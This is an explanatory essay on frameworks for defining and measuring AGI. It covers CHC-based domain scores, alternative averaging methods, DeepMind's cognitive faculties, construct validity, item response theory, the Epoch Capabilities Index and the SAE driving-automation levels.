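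| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens someone has after buying more | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Decide whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a can are mouldy | 0% | 7% |
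| Working memory | Pick out the nonsense words in a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses for a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0% | 6% |
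| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks rather than providing a fixed set of questions or a program to mark the answers. Anyone can try the tasks on a model and judge the results, using the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on an existing benchmark as necessary but not sufficient, and they suggest rewording questions to detect models that have trained on them. This approach should make the framework go out of date more slowly than an ordinary benchmark. It also means that two graders can give the same model different scores, which Hendrycks and colleagues accept.

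CHC theory supplied the domains but not the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. GPT-5 averages 90% on knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and 35% on the other six domains. Its total score would be about 74% if the four strong domains counted for 70% of the total instead of 40%, and 46% if they counted for 20%. Within the domains, induction counts for 4% of the total and planning for only 1%, and it's hard to see how a study of human test scores could justify that ratio.

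GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in all ten domains, so it is the more capable system on this list whatever weights the domains are given. The weights do affect the measured size of its improvement and of the gap that remains, and people usually quote the scores to show these two things.

A score of 100%, the top of the scale, represents mastery of everything on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Many well-educated adults can't do calculus or keep a beat, so they would presumably score below the level set for AGI.

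In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both now old, and nobody seems to have published a full score for a 2026 model. After Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence. It listed strong results in areas such as mathematics and computer use, but noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

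A new score might rise less than you would expect from the news of 2026. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the famous theorems AI systems have proved since then couldn't add any points. GPT-5 lacked 43 points, 39 of them in memory, vision, hearing and speed.

This answers the presupposition argument much more completely than DeepMind's original levels did. Anyone can see which abilities count, how much each one counts and what the pass mark is. Nothing is hidden, so the weak form of the argument no longer applies. Answering the strong form requires a definition of intelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer. They define AGI by comparison with a person and never say what makes the person intelligent.

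### Averages that punish weak spots

Adding up the domain scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory, which they compare to amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) keeps the single number but averages the domain scores differently.

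Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in the tenth. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean is 900 ÷ 10 = 90. To find the geometric mean, we multiply the ten scores together and take the tenth root. One of the scores is 0, so the product is 0 and the geometric mean is 0. The harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of 1 ÷ each score, is harsher still on low scores:

| Score in the tenth domain | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
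|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

All three belong to one family. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *sₙ*, the general formula is:

AGI*ₚ* = ((*s*₁*ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ*) ÷ *n*)^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. As *p* approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and as *p* falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest domain score. Fourati averages the result over every *p* from −1 to 1, which is the area under the curve divided by the width of that range. GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with plain averages of 27% and 58%. The plain average for GPT-5 is one point higher than its published total.

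The intuition behind this is sound, since a person who could remember nothing new would struggle in almost any job, even if they were very good at algebra. But the results are very sensitive to details such as how the formula handles a score of 0. The formula breaks down on a 0 when *p* is negative, so Fourati replaces each 0 with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0 because it scores 0 on long-term memory, and Fourati reports 16% only because of this substitution. If he had replaced the 0 with 1% instead, the geometric mean would have been about 39%.

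The geometric mean depends even more than the arithmetic mean on how the domains are divided. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing memories and retrieving them as separate domains. Suppose we merged the two into a single memory domain, in which GPT-5 would score 20%, and weighted the nine resulting domains equally. Without any improvement in the model, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 61% and its geometric mean from 0 to 54%.

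Fourati also argues that the lower scores fit better with results on difficult benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves needn't match the percentage of mental abilities it has, even if both are accurate. GPT-6.2 Astra later solved nearly all of the same puzzles, and few people would infer that its abilities were nearly complete.

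The measure makes "no assumptions about the underlying ontology", so it works with any list of abilities. Fourati also applies it to a collection of 17 benchmarks unrelated to CHC theory. It therefore can't determine which abilities make up intelligence. It does draw attention to how far one ability can make up for another, a part of the account that weights don't specify. Two people could agree on all ten domains and on equal weights, and still disagree about whether excellent mathematical ability makes up for amnesia.

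### DeepMind's ten faculties

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, three of whom had co-written the original levels, drew up another list from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and self-control. Two more faculties, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine the basic ones.

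Hendrycks and colleagues also have ten headings, but the two lists treat some abilities quite differently:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | a tenth of the score | important, but not one of the faculties |
| Mathematics | a tenth of the score | no faculty of its own |
| Metacognition | no domain of its own | one of the ten faculties |
| Social understanding | spread over several domains | one of the ten faculties |
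| Controlling a body | left out | part of generation |

Burnell and colleagues leave out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. That is sensible, but it would also be sensible to include speed, because psychologists have long tested how quickly people think. Research on human minds therefore narrows the choice of list but doesn't settle it.

DeepMind's proposed test has three stages. First, testers would give the system many tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, including some that are easy for people but hard for AI. The tasks should be secret so that no system can train on them, and an independent body should check the tasks and the results. Second, adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Third, the testers would report the system's percentile in each faculty as a profile.

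A profile avoids Fourati's problem of choosing an average, but interpreting the profile reintroduces levels. Burnell and colleagues describe one system that is above the median in all ten faculties and another at the 99th percentile in all ten. Those are the thresholds for "Competent" and "Exceptional" on the old scale, but now the weakest faculty decides the result, which is the extreme end of Fourati's family of averages.

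This is a demanding standard, because few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. If scores followed bell curves and every pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, it would be one in 11. Under those same assumptions, a system exactly at the median in every faculty would outdo only about one person in 11 at everything. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above all ten medians can match at least half of the sample, but the people it beats at reasoning may not be the same people it beats at social cognition. At the 99th percentile the problem nearly disappears, because at least 90% of people must be below the system in every faculty.

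Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point and say they didn't set out to write "*the* definitive account of all of cognition". They hypothesize that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do. Their account is more useful than a bare convention because this hypothesis could turn out to be wrong. If a system with very poor attention could do everything an ordinary adult does, attention would have to come off the list. Burnell and colleagues admit that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

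They also criticise earlier proposals, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for lacking robust comparisons with people, but their own paper has none either. Its three profiles describe imaginary systems, and nobody seems to have published a complete profile of a real one since. The main difficulty is a shortage of good tests, so DeepMind announced a $200,000 competition to design some for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

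In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon describes an entry that won a prize for testing executive functions. In one of its games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal changes halfway through, and a good player notices and switches plans. Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, called this a "critical mistake", and kept building it.

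Most of us would recognise that as a failure of executive function, so the game seems to capture something on DeepMind's list. But only five people tried the games before the competition, and a profile needs a large, representative sample. The designer also had no evidence that doing well in the games predicts success at practical work. Psychologists have accumulated such evidence over decades, but there is very little of it for language models.

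Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes a later DeepMind test, which uses 544 prompts to check whether models can answer simple, everyday questions correctly every time. Reliability isn't one of the ten faculties, although Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task. Psychologists can mostly assume that an adult who knows what a spoon is for one day will still know the next.

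### Do human categories fit machines?

CHC theory summarises how scores vary together among people, and an AI system's abilities may not divide up in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues found some odd combinations. In auditory processing, GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling apart the sounds that make up words. In speed, it got full marks for reading, writing and arithmetic and none for the other seven tasks. GPT-4 got full marks for writing but none for a test of recognising letters, because it handled text in chunks rather than letter by letter. A child who writes good essays can normally say which letter is missing from a short word.

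A theory built on differences between people can also leave out abilities that nearly everyone shares. Almost every adult can recognise a chair, so scores on a chair-recognition test would hardly vary, and no statistical method could find a "chair factor" in them. Hendrycks and colleagues do add some questions that nearly everyone can answer, such as what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, but they can't use CHC theory to work out which other universal abilities to test in a machine. The theory also leaves out abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and the way language models take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it.

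Another worry is that the labels encourage people to explain machines as if they were human. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, discuss the "ascription fallacy", the mistake of concluding from humanlike results that a machine produces them in a humanlike way. Their main example is Centaur, a language model that other researchers had trained on more than ten million human decisions from 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices well, and its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues tested other language models on a well-known decision task from those experiments. These models had no special training on the task and were only told how it worked, but they fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did.

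That counts against treating Centaur as a theory of the human mind, but much less against DeepMind's framework, which concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. Burnell and colleagues can also reply to the objection about categories that they want to compare AI with humans, not to describe machine minds. A hotel manager who wants to know whether a robot can replace a receptionist will start from a list of the receptionist's duties, whether or not the robot's software has separate parts for greeting guests and handing out keys. Both groups use the term AGI to make a claim about matching people, so a list of what people can do is a reasonable place to look.

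The reply works less well when the test restricts how a system may do something. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to hide a weakness. For example, a model with no lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier conversations or search a database. They think such workarounds are inefficient, break down over days or weeks of work, and give a false impression of generality. This is often true of current technology, but if a future system looked things up so quickly and reliably that its users never noticed a gap, it would be strange to say it had amnesia. People who keep diaries and models that work through a problem in writing before they answer also use one ability to support another. Nobody has given a clear rule for which kinds of help count as part of the system.

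DeepMind is less strict about this than Hendrycks and colleagues, and would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system that searches the internet during a history test is demonstrating search rather than memory. They would decide case by case which tools to allow, and give human participants the same ones. A system with an excellent tool for storing and retrieving information might therefore do well on DeepMind's memory tests and badly on those of Hendrycks and colleagues.

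A human-based test could support the claim that any system with full marks is an AGI, or the claim that every AGI would get full marks. The first is fairly plausible for both lists. The second is much riskier, because a machine might do everything a well-educated adult does with a very different set of abilities. For example, a group of simple programs might run a school competently together, even though each is hopeless on its own. Testing them one at a time, or cutting the links between them to see what each remembers, would miss what they can do together. So a low score can show that a system lacks some human abilities, but it can't by itself show that the system lacks general intelligence.

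Human categories also come back in through the choice of test questions. Nobody can test every piece of reasoning that an adult might do, so testers use a sample. A short reasoning test works for people because those who do well on it tend to reason well elsewhere, but that pattern was found in humans and may not hold for AI systems. A model could solve all the puzzles in the sample and fail at similar ones outside it, or, like GPT-5, transcribe speech perfectly and be unable to follow a beat. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge this risk as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. To find out whether "reasoning" is a single ability in AI systems, researchers would have to examine which of the systems' scores rise and fall together, as psychologists did for people.

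## Can the pattern of test scores show what is being measured?

Some philosophers and psychologists think a word like "reasoning" can get its meaning from how reasoning scores relate to other scores and to what happens outside the test. If they are right, researchers could start testing without a definition of intelligence and work out what the word means from the results.

### Meaning from a network

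In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl discussed how psychologists could establish construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. They proposed using a "nomological network", a web of lawful links between constructs and things people can observe. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, recommends the same approach for language models.

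A chess bishop is defined entirely by how it moves and what it can do to other pieces. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning is defined in roughly the same way, as whatever shows up in tasks such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, goes along with a good working memory, and is unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the scores on a reasoning test fit all these expectations, that is evidence that the test measures reasoning.

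But Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the network before they write the test, because otherwise they may leave out part of what they meant to measure. He would start with CHC theory, psychologists' classification of human abilities, and revise it using results from AI systems. This approach therefore needs no definition of intelligence, which counts against the strong form of the presupposition argument. It still needs a draft theory of which abilities belong together, and that is an account of intelligence in the weak sense.

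Revising the draft is also difficult. Suppose a model scores very well on a reasoning test but poorly on a working memory test, contrary to the network's prediction. Either test may be bad, or reasoning may not depend on working memory in machines. Freiesleben would suspect the tests first, since AI researchers have little practice at validating them. If researchers change the network instead, they change what "reasoning" means, and two teams that change it differently will no longer be measuring the same thing.

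The psychologist Denny Borsboom thinks this approach is too weak. In his view, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores, as heat causes the mercury in a thermometer to rise. A network can't establish this, and he doubts that it can even identify a single attribute. If all we know about a trait is that it grows during childhood, runs in families and goes along with good school grades, it could be either intelligence or vocabulary.

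Freiesleben replies that psychologists' networks are thin because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests, while anyone can run a language model on dozens of benchmarks. A denser network would rule out more candidates. He also thinks Borsboom's standard can't currently be met for language models, because researchers who study their inner workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks like addition. That seems right in practice, but it doesn't show that the surviving candidate causes anything.

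### Should the concept come first?

Hanna Wallach and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers must make a concept explicit before they can properly validate a test of it. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, illustrate this process with mathematical ability. It begins with a background concept, which is the various things people mean by the term. A software engineer may care whether a model gets the right answers in an application, while a cognitive scientist may care whether it works like a human mind. Someone then has to choose one meaning for a given purpose and write it down, which gives the systematised concept. Researchers need that written definition before they can design an instrument, collect measurements and check them against it.

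This position is closer to Cronbach and Meehl's than it looks. Wallach and colleagues ask for a stipulated definition of mathematical ability that suits a purpose, not the one true definition. Freiesleben also wants something written down before testing starts. The main difference seems to be how people can respond to surprising results. A written definition gives them a fixed standard for criticizing the test, whereas a network also lets them criticize the standard.

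Most language-model benchmarks lack a widely agreed definition of what they test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 papers that introduced such benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but the reviewers judged 48% of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition.

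Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, even by Bean and colleagues' fairly generous count. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Researchers also often chose questions for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing an exam that pupils sit without calculators. The numbers in such an exam keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score is little evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers.

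These figures involve a lot of judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is roughly chance and 1 is perfect. The sample also stops in 2024. Still, most benchmarks could be well defined only if the reviewers were wrong very often.

### Do tests of the same thing agree?

Cronbach and Meehl's idea leads to two checks. Tests of the same thing should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of something else (discriminant validity). Two tape measures should rank a group of people in the same order, and a bathroom scale should rank them somewhat differently.

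In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tried this on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, which gave four capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven aspects of safety, such as bias. They ran 53 models on every benchmark, dropped eight that gave unusable or unreliable rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models.

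The capability benchmarks passed the convergent check but mostly failed the discriminant one. Scores on different reasoning benchmarks correlated with each other, but they correlated about as strongly with scores on knowledge benchmarks. Many safety benchmarks failed the convergent check. Tests of bias, for example, often ranked the models in unrelated or opposite orders.

The correlation between two benchmarks sometimes depended more on their format than on their subject. Desai and colleagues estimated that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing a scoring format raised the correlation between two benchmarks by 0.275, while sharing a subject raised it by 0.138. A multiple-choice test of refusal behaved more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-answer refusal tests.

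BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, seems to be largely a reasoning test. For example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and has to say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might say John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlate more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

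The close correlation between reasoning and knowledge scores doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are one ability in AI systems. People's height and arm length are different things, but correct measurements of them are also closely correlated. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could raise both scores even if reasoning and knowledge are distinct. The disagreement between safety tests is ambiguous too. "Bias" may be a collection of things that needn't go together, like the five signs doctors add up in the Apgar score for newborn babies. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that without a clear statement of what each benchmark is meant to measure, nobody can tell a bad test from a good test of something slightly different. This is a strong point in favour of Wallach's order of work.

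### Item response theory

A score depends on the test as well as on the test-taker. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates both together, so it can compare students who sat different exams. A common version uses this formula:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the test-taker's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty, and the slope α measures how sharply the test separates people whose ability is near *D*. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%.

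Suppose three models take two tests, and the slope of both tests is 1:

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 27% |
| Q | 50% | not taken |
| R | not taken | 50% |

We can set the difficulty of X at 0, since the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Q scores 50% on X, so Q's ability is also 0. P scores 73%, which the formula gives for an ability of 1. But P gets only 27% on Y, so Y must be one unit above P, at 2. R scores 50% on Y, so R's ability is 2. Q and R got the same score and never took the same test, but R's ability is two units higher, and the formula predicts that R would score 88% on X. Real scores never fit the formula exactly, so a computer searches for the values that fit best.

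The comparison of Q and R depends entirely on P and on the assumption that each model has a single ability. If X is a maths test, Y is a test about pictures and P is a maths specialist, Y will look harder than it is and R will get too much credit.

Desai and colleagues used IRT to test this assumption. For a pair of benchmarks, they gave each model either one ability for both or a separate ability for each, then predicted answers they had held back. They scored the predictions on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1. For knowledge and reasoning, using separate abilities improved the score by only 0.011. The improvement was 0.062 when they paired benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests with benchmarks that penalise refusing harmless ones. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other, so a single ability can't describe their performance on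 both.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses the same formula to put AI models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The dataset had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations, and IRT made it possible to link models that had few or no tests in common. The method also helps compare models over long periods. Two old models may both score zero on a hard maths benchmark, and two new ones may both get nearly everything right on an easy one, but the index can still separate the models in each pair by their results on other benchmarks.

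The index now draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula does not fix a zero point or a unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML (slope 0.08) and 72% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21).

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the scale, which has no maximum, according to Epoch's newsletter. By the formula, a model at 174 should score about 91% on WeirdML and over 99% on ARC-AGI. The number means little beyond these predictions, since Epoch AI says that absolute values are meaningless and only comparisons between models matter.

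Epoch also says that the scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. If so, the index could compare the sizes of improvements, which ordinal levels can't do. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. The ECI's steps are equal because of its formula. A ten-point rise anywhere on the scale multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight, which takes its success rate from 20% to 67%, or from 90% to 99%. Whether those are equal improvements is a matter of opinion, and a different formula could stretch one part of the scale without changing the order of the models.

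Epoch calculates statistically how much each benchmark counts, but people still choose the benchmarks. Epoch looks for ones that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. A highly specialised model can get a low score despite being excellent in its own field. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They would prefer to use results for individual questions, as IRT normally does, but those are often unavailable.

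The choice of benchmarks can change which model ranks higher. GPT-6 Astra initially scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. But on software benchmarks alone, Fable led 167 to 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

### What would a common factor prove?

A single scale works as well as it does because AI benchmarks mostly rank models in a similar order. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for those in different categories. People's scores on mental tests show a similar pattern, from which psychologists derived g. But a common factor only summarises correlations, and several things could produce them in AI.

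Scores on two tests can correlate simply because the models were released at different times. Suppose AI companies improve their models' maths and medical knowledge every year through completely separate work. The 2022 models score around 20% on both tests, the 2024 models around 50% and the 2026 models around 80%. Across all the models, the correlation between the two scores would be nearly perfect, even if models that did better in maths than others from the same year did no better in medicine.

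Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, looked for this effect in a public leaderboard with 421 model versions and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitated professional work or long tasks with software tools. The main results come from only the 96 versions that had all twelve scores. Zhu extracted three factors, and the largest accounted for 74.5% of the variation the three captured together. Release date accounted for about half of the differences between models on the largest factor. Removing the trend over time lowered that factor's share to 59.6%, but with so few models, the drop could have been due to chance.

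Zhu also asked whether the economic benchmarks measure a separate economic ability, and got different answers from two reasonable tests. Under the usual statistical rule, the scores had only one factor, so there was no separate ability. Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors accounted for 81%. The improvement was small and disappeared with some prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data worse. Three factors also predicted most of the non-economic benchmarks better than the average did. The scores therefore contain more than one dimension, but none that can be called economic ability.

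The number of factors a study finds depends partly on the researcher's rule for how large a pattern must be to count as one. Zhu cites a 2023 study that found three factors in 29 models and a later study that found eight in 60. Factor analysis can't establish how many kinds of ability AI systems have without such a rule.

Model size is another possible source of the common factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found that the dominant factor in a public leaderboard of language models largely reflected how many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) each model had. But adjusting the scores for size left much of the agreement between tests in place. According to Zhu, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

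However, bigger models may score higher because size makes them more able, so size and general ability aren't necessarily rival explanations. Older children similarly know more than younger ones, but that doesn't mean a vocabulary test measures age. Kearns builds this idea into a different statistical model, in which size affects abilities, and abilities affect scores along with some measurement error. This model described the data better than an ordinary factor model and predicted results on unseen benchmarks better than a method based only on how performance grows with scale.

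In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In the "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them. Similarly, a big supermarket may have better bread, fish and flowers than a corner shop because it spends more on each.

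Burnham found one dimension that accounted for about half of the variation in scores, and a much weaker one that he calls "Claudiness". Models high on Claudiness, mainly Anthropic's Claude models, were good at acting on a computer but worse at vision and advanced maths. Anthropic had concentrated on programming, and this didn't make its models exceptional at maths. Burnham takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If scores on it still followed the common factor, the deep world would look more likely. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't easily tell what would be unusual for a model.

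The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a high score as a sign of general intelligence. In the deep world, a model that scores 174 should also do well on tasks nobody has tested, whereas in the contingent world it should do well mainly on tasks that somebody has paid to make models better at.

Scores alone can't show how far a result generalizes. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) gives the example of a model that does well on a legal benchmark. The model may be good at legal reasoning, or only at answering questions about a supplied text. Both explanations fit every score, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model would serve a lawyer who needs it to find the current law. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is right. Reynolds adds that even a well-supported nomological network wouldn't show that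 the model keeps the ability when a company builds it into a product.

The way to find out is to look at outcomes, which Cronbach and Meehl's network was supposed to include. The ECI predicts METR's measure, the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, reasonably well. Ho and colleagues found that it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But METR's measure is also based on a set of test tasks.

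In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch also tested models on work its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of the index. A model can therefore have the highest score so far without being good enough for a particular job, though this doesn't show that the index ranks models wrongly.

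### Where to cut the scale

DeepMind's levels have no fixed tasks. The ECI could give level scales a better foundation in that respect, because it has a public list of benchmarks, a formula and a range of uncertainty for every model. Someone could define Level 2 as starting at an ECI score of 150 and Level 3 at 180.

However, the scores give no reason to choose those numbers. Celsius could build his thermometer scale around freezing and boiling because water visibly changes at those points. Nobody has found a point on the ECI where models start to behave differently in kind. The formula puts benchmarks and models on the same scale, so a line could be drawn at the middle of a benchmark's range. But each benchmark has a different difficulty, so somebody would still have to say which one matters and why 50% is enough.

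DeepMind sets the thresholds for its levels by comparison with people, and testers could try to place people on the index by giving them the same benchmarks. That works only if the same tests are hard for both people and models. Models that could do mathematics beyond most people at first failed at ARC-AGI-3's games, which people could solve. Such a test would need separate difficulty ratings for humans and machines, but a single scale allows only one rating per test.

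Even an arbitrary line between levels would be awkward to apply. If a level began at 165, GPT-6 Astra would have reached it with its first score of 166, while Claude Fable 5.1 would have fallen short with 164. On the software benchmarks, Fable would have been above the line and Astra below it. Epoch also recalculates all the scores together as new results come in, so a model's score can change even when the model hasn't. By November, Epoch's score for Astra was 169.

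## Can levels be defined by their use instead of by intelligence?

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no built-in boundaries between levels, but a practical decision can supply one. Engineers set a weight limit on a bridge because heavier lorries might damage it, and they don't need a theory of what makes a lorry big. Some scales for machines likewise start from a job or a decision and don't use the word "intelligence".

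### Who drives, and who takes over?

DeepMind modelled its levels on the ones engineers use for self-driving cars. SAE International, an association of vehicle and aircraft engineers, defines those levels in its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The standard sorts driving systems by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road, who takes over when something goes wrong, and the conditions in which the system works.

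| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | driver | driver | driver | not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | driver and system | driver | driver | limited |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | system | driver | driver | limited |
| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | system | system | a person who stays ready | limited |
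| 4: High Driving Automation | system | system | system | limited |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | system | system | system | unlimited |

A Level 1 system controls either the steering or the speed, as adaptive cruise control does, and a Level 2 system controls both. At both levels, the driver still has to watch the road. A Level 3 system monitors the road, but somebody must be ready to take over when it alerts them. A Level 4 system doesn't need anyone on standby. If it fails or reaches the edge of the area it can handle, it stops safely, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder and turning on the hazard lights. A Level 5 system can drive anywhere a "typically skilled human driver" could reasonably go.

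Apart from that phrase, the level definitions barely cover driving skill, because they describe how a person and a machine divide the work. A Level 4 shuttle might drive slowly around a university campus, while a Level 2 system handles motorway traffic very well. SAE International calls the levels nominal, not ordinal, meaning that the numbers are only names and Level 4 isn't "better" than Level 3. Each step up leaves the person with less to do, but it doesn't necessarily mean the machine drives better.

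The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the system to do, and SAE thinks no set of tests could conclusively establish it. If the person in a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car is still at Level 3, because that person is still responsible for taking over. But a manufacturer can assign the wrong level. A supposed Level 4 system that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over is at Level 3.

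DeepMind's performance levels are numbered like SAE's, but unlike SAE's they need a theory of skill. "Expert" is supposed to be better than "Competent", so somebody has to say better at what. DeepMind's separate autonomy scale is closer to SAE's. A hospital could write a similar scale for an AI system that reads X-rays, based on whether a doctor checks every scan, only the scans the system is unsure about, or none. The hospital wouldn't have to define intelligence, but before choosing a level it would need to know how often the system misses a fracture. Likewise, SAE's levels help drivers work out whether it's all right to read a book and help lawmakers specify which cars a law covers, but they don't measure how well a car drives, which is better judged from its crash record.

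### What the driving levels assume

In *Talking about automated vehicles* (2021), Hopkins and Schwanen of the University of Oxford argue that the levels also influence how people think about transport. They say the public discussion follows a "techno-centric, expert-dominated logic" and want more attention given to how places differ. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues summarise Hopkins and Schwanen's main complaints as being that the levels promote a single vision in which automation is the future of transport, leave that vision to experts, and help remove obstacles for the industry.

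A scale that runs from 0 to 5 makes Level 5 look like the goal, even if the accompanying text says that higher levels aren't better. But a town that wants to get elderly people to hospital might do best with a Level 4 minibus on one fixed route, or with more ordinary buses, and neither would count as progress towards Level 5.

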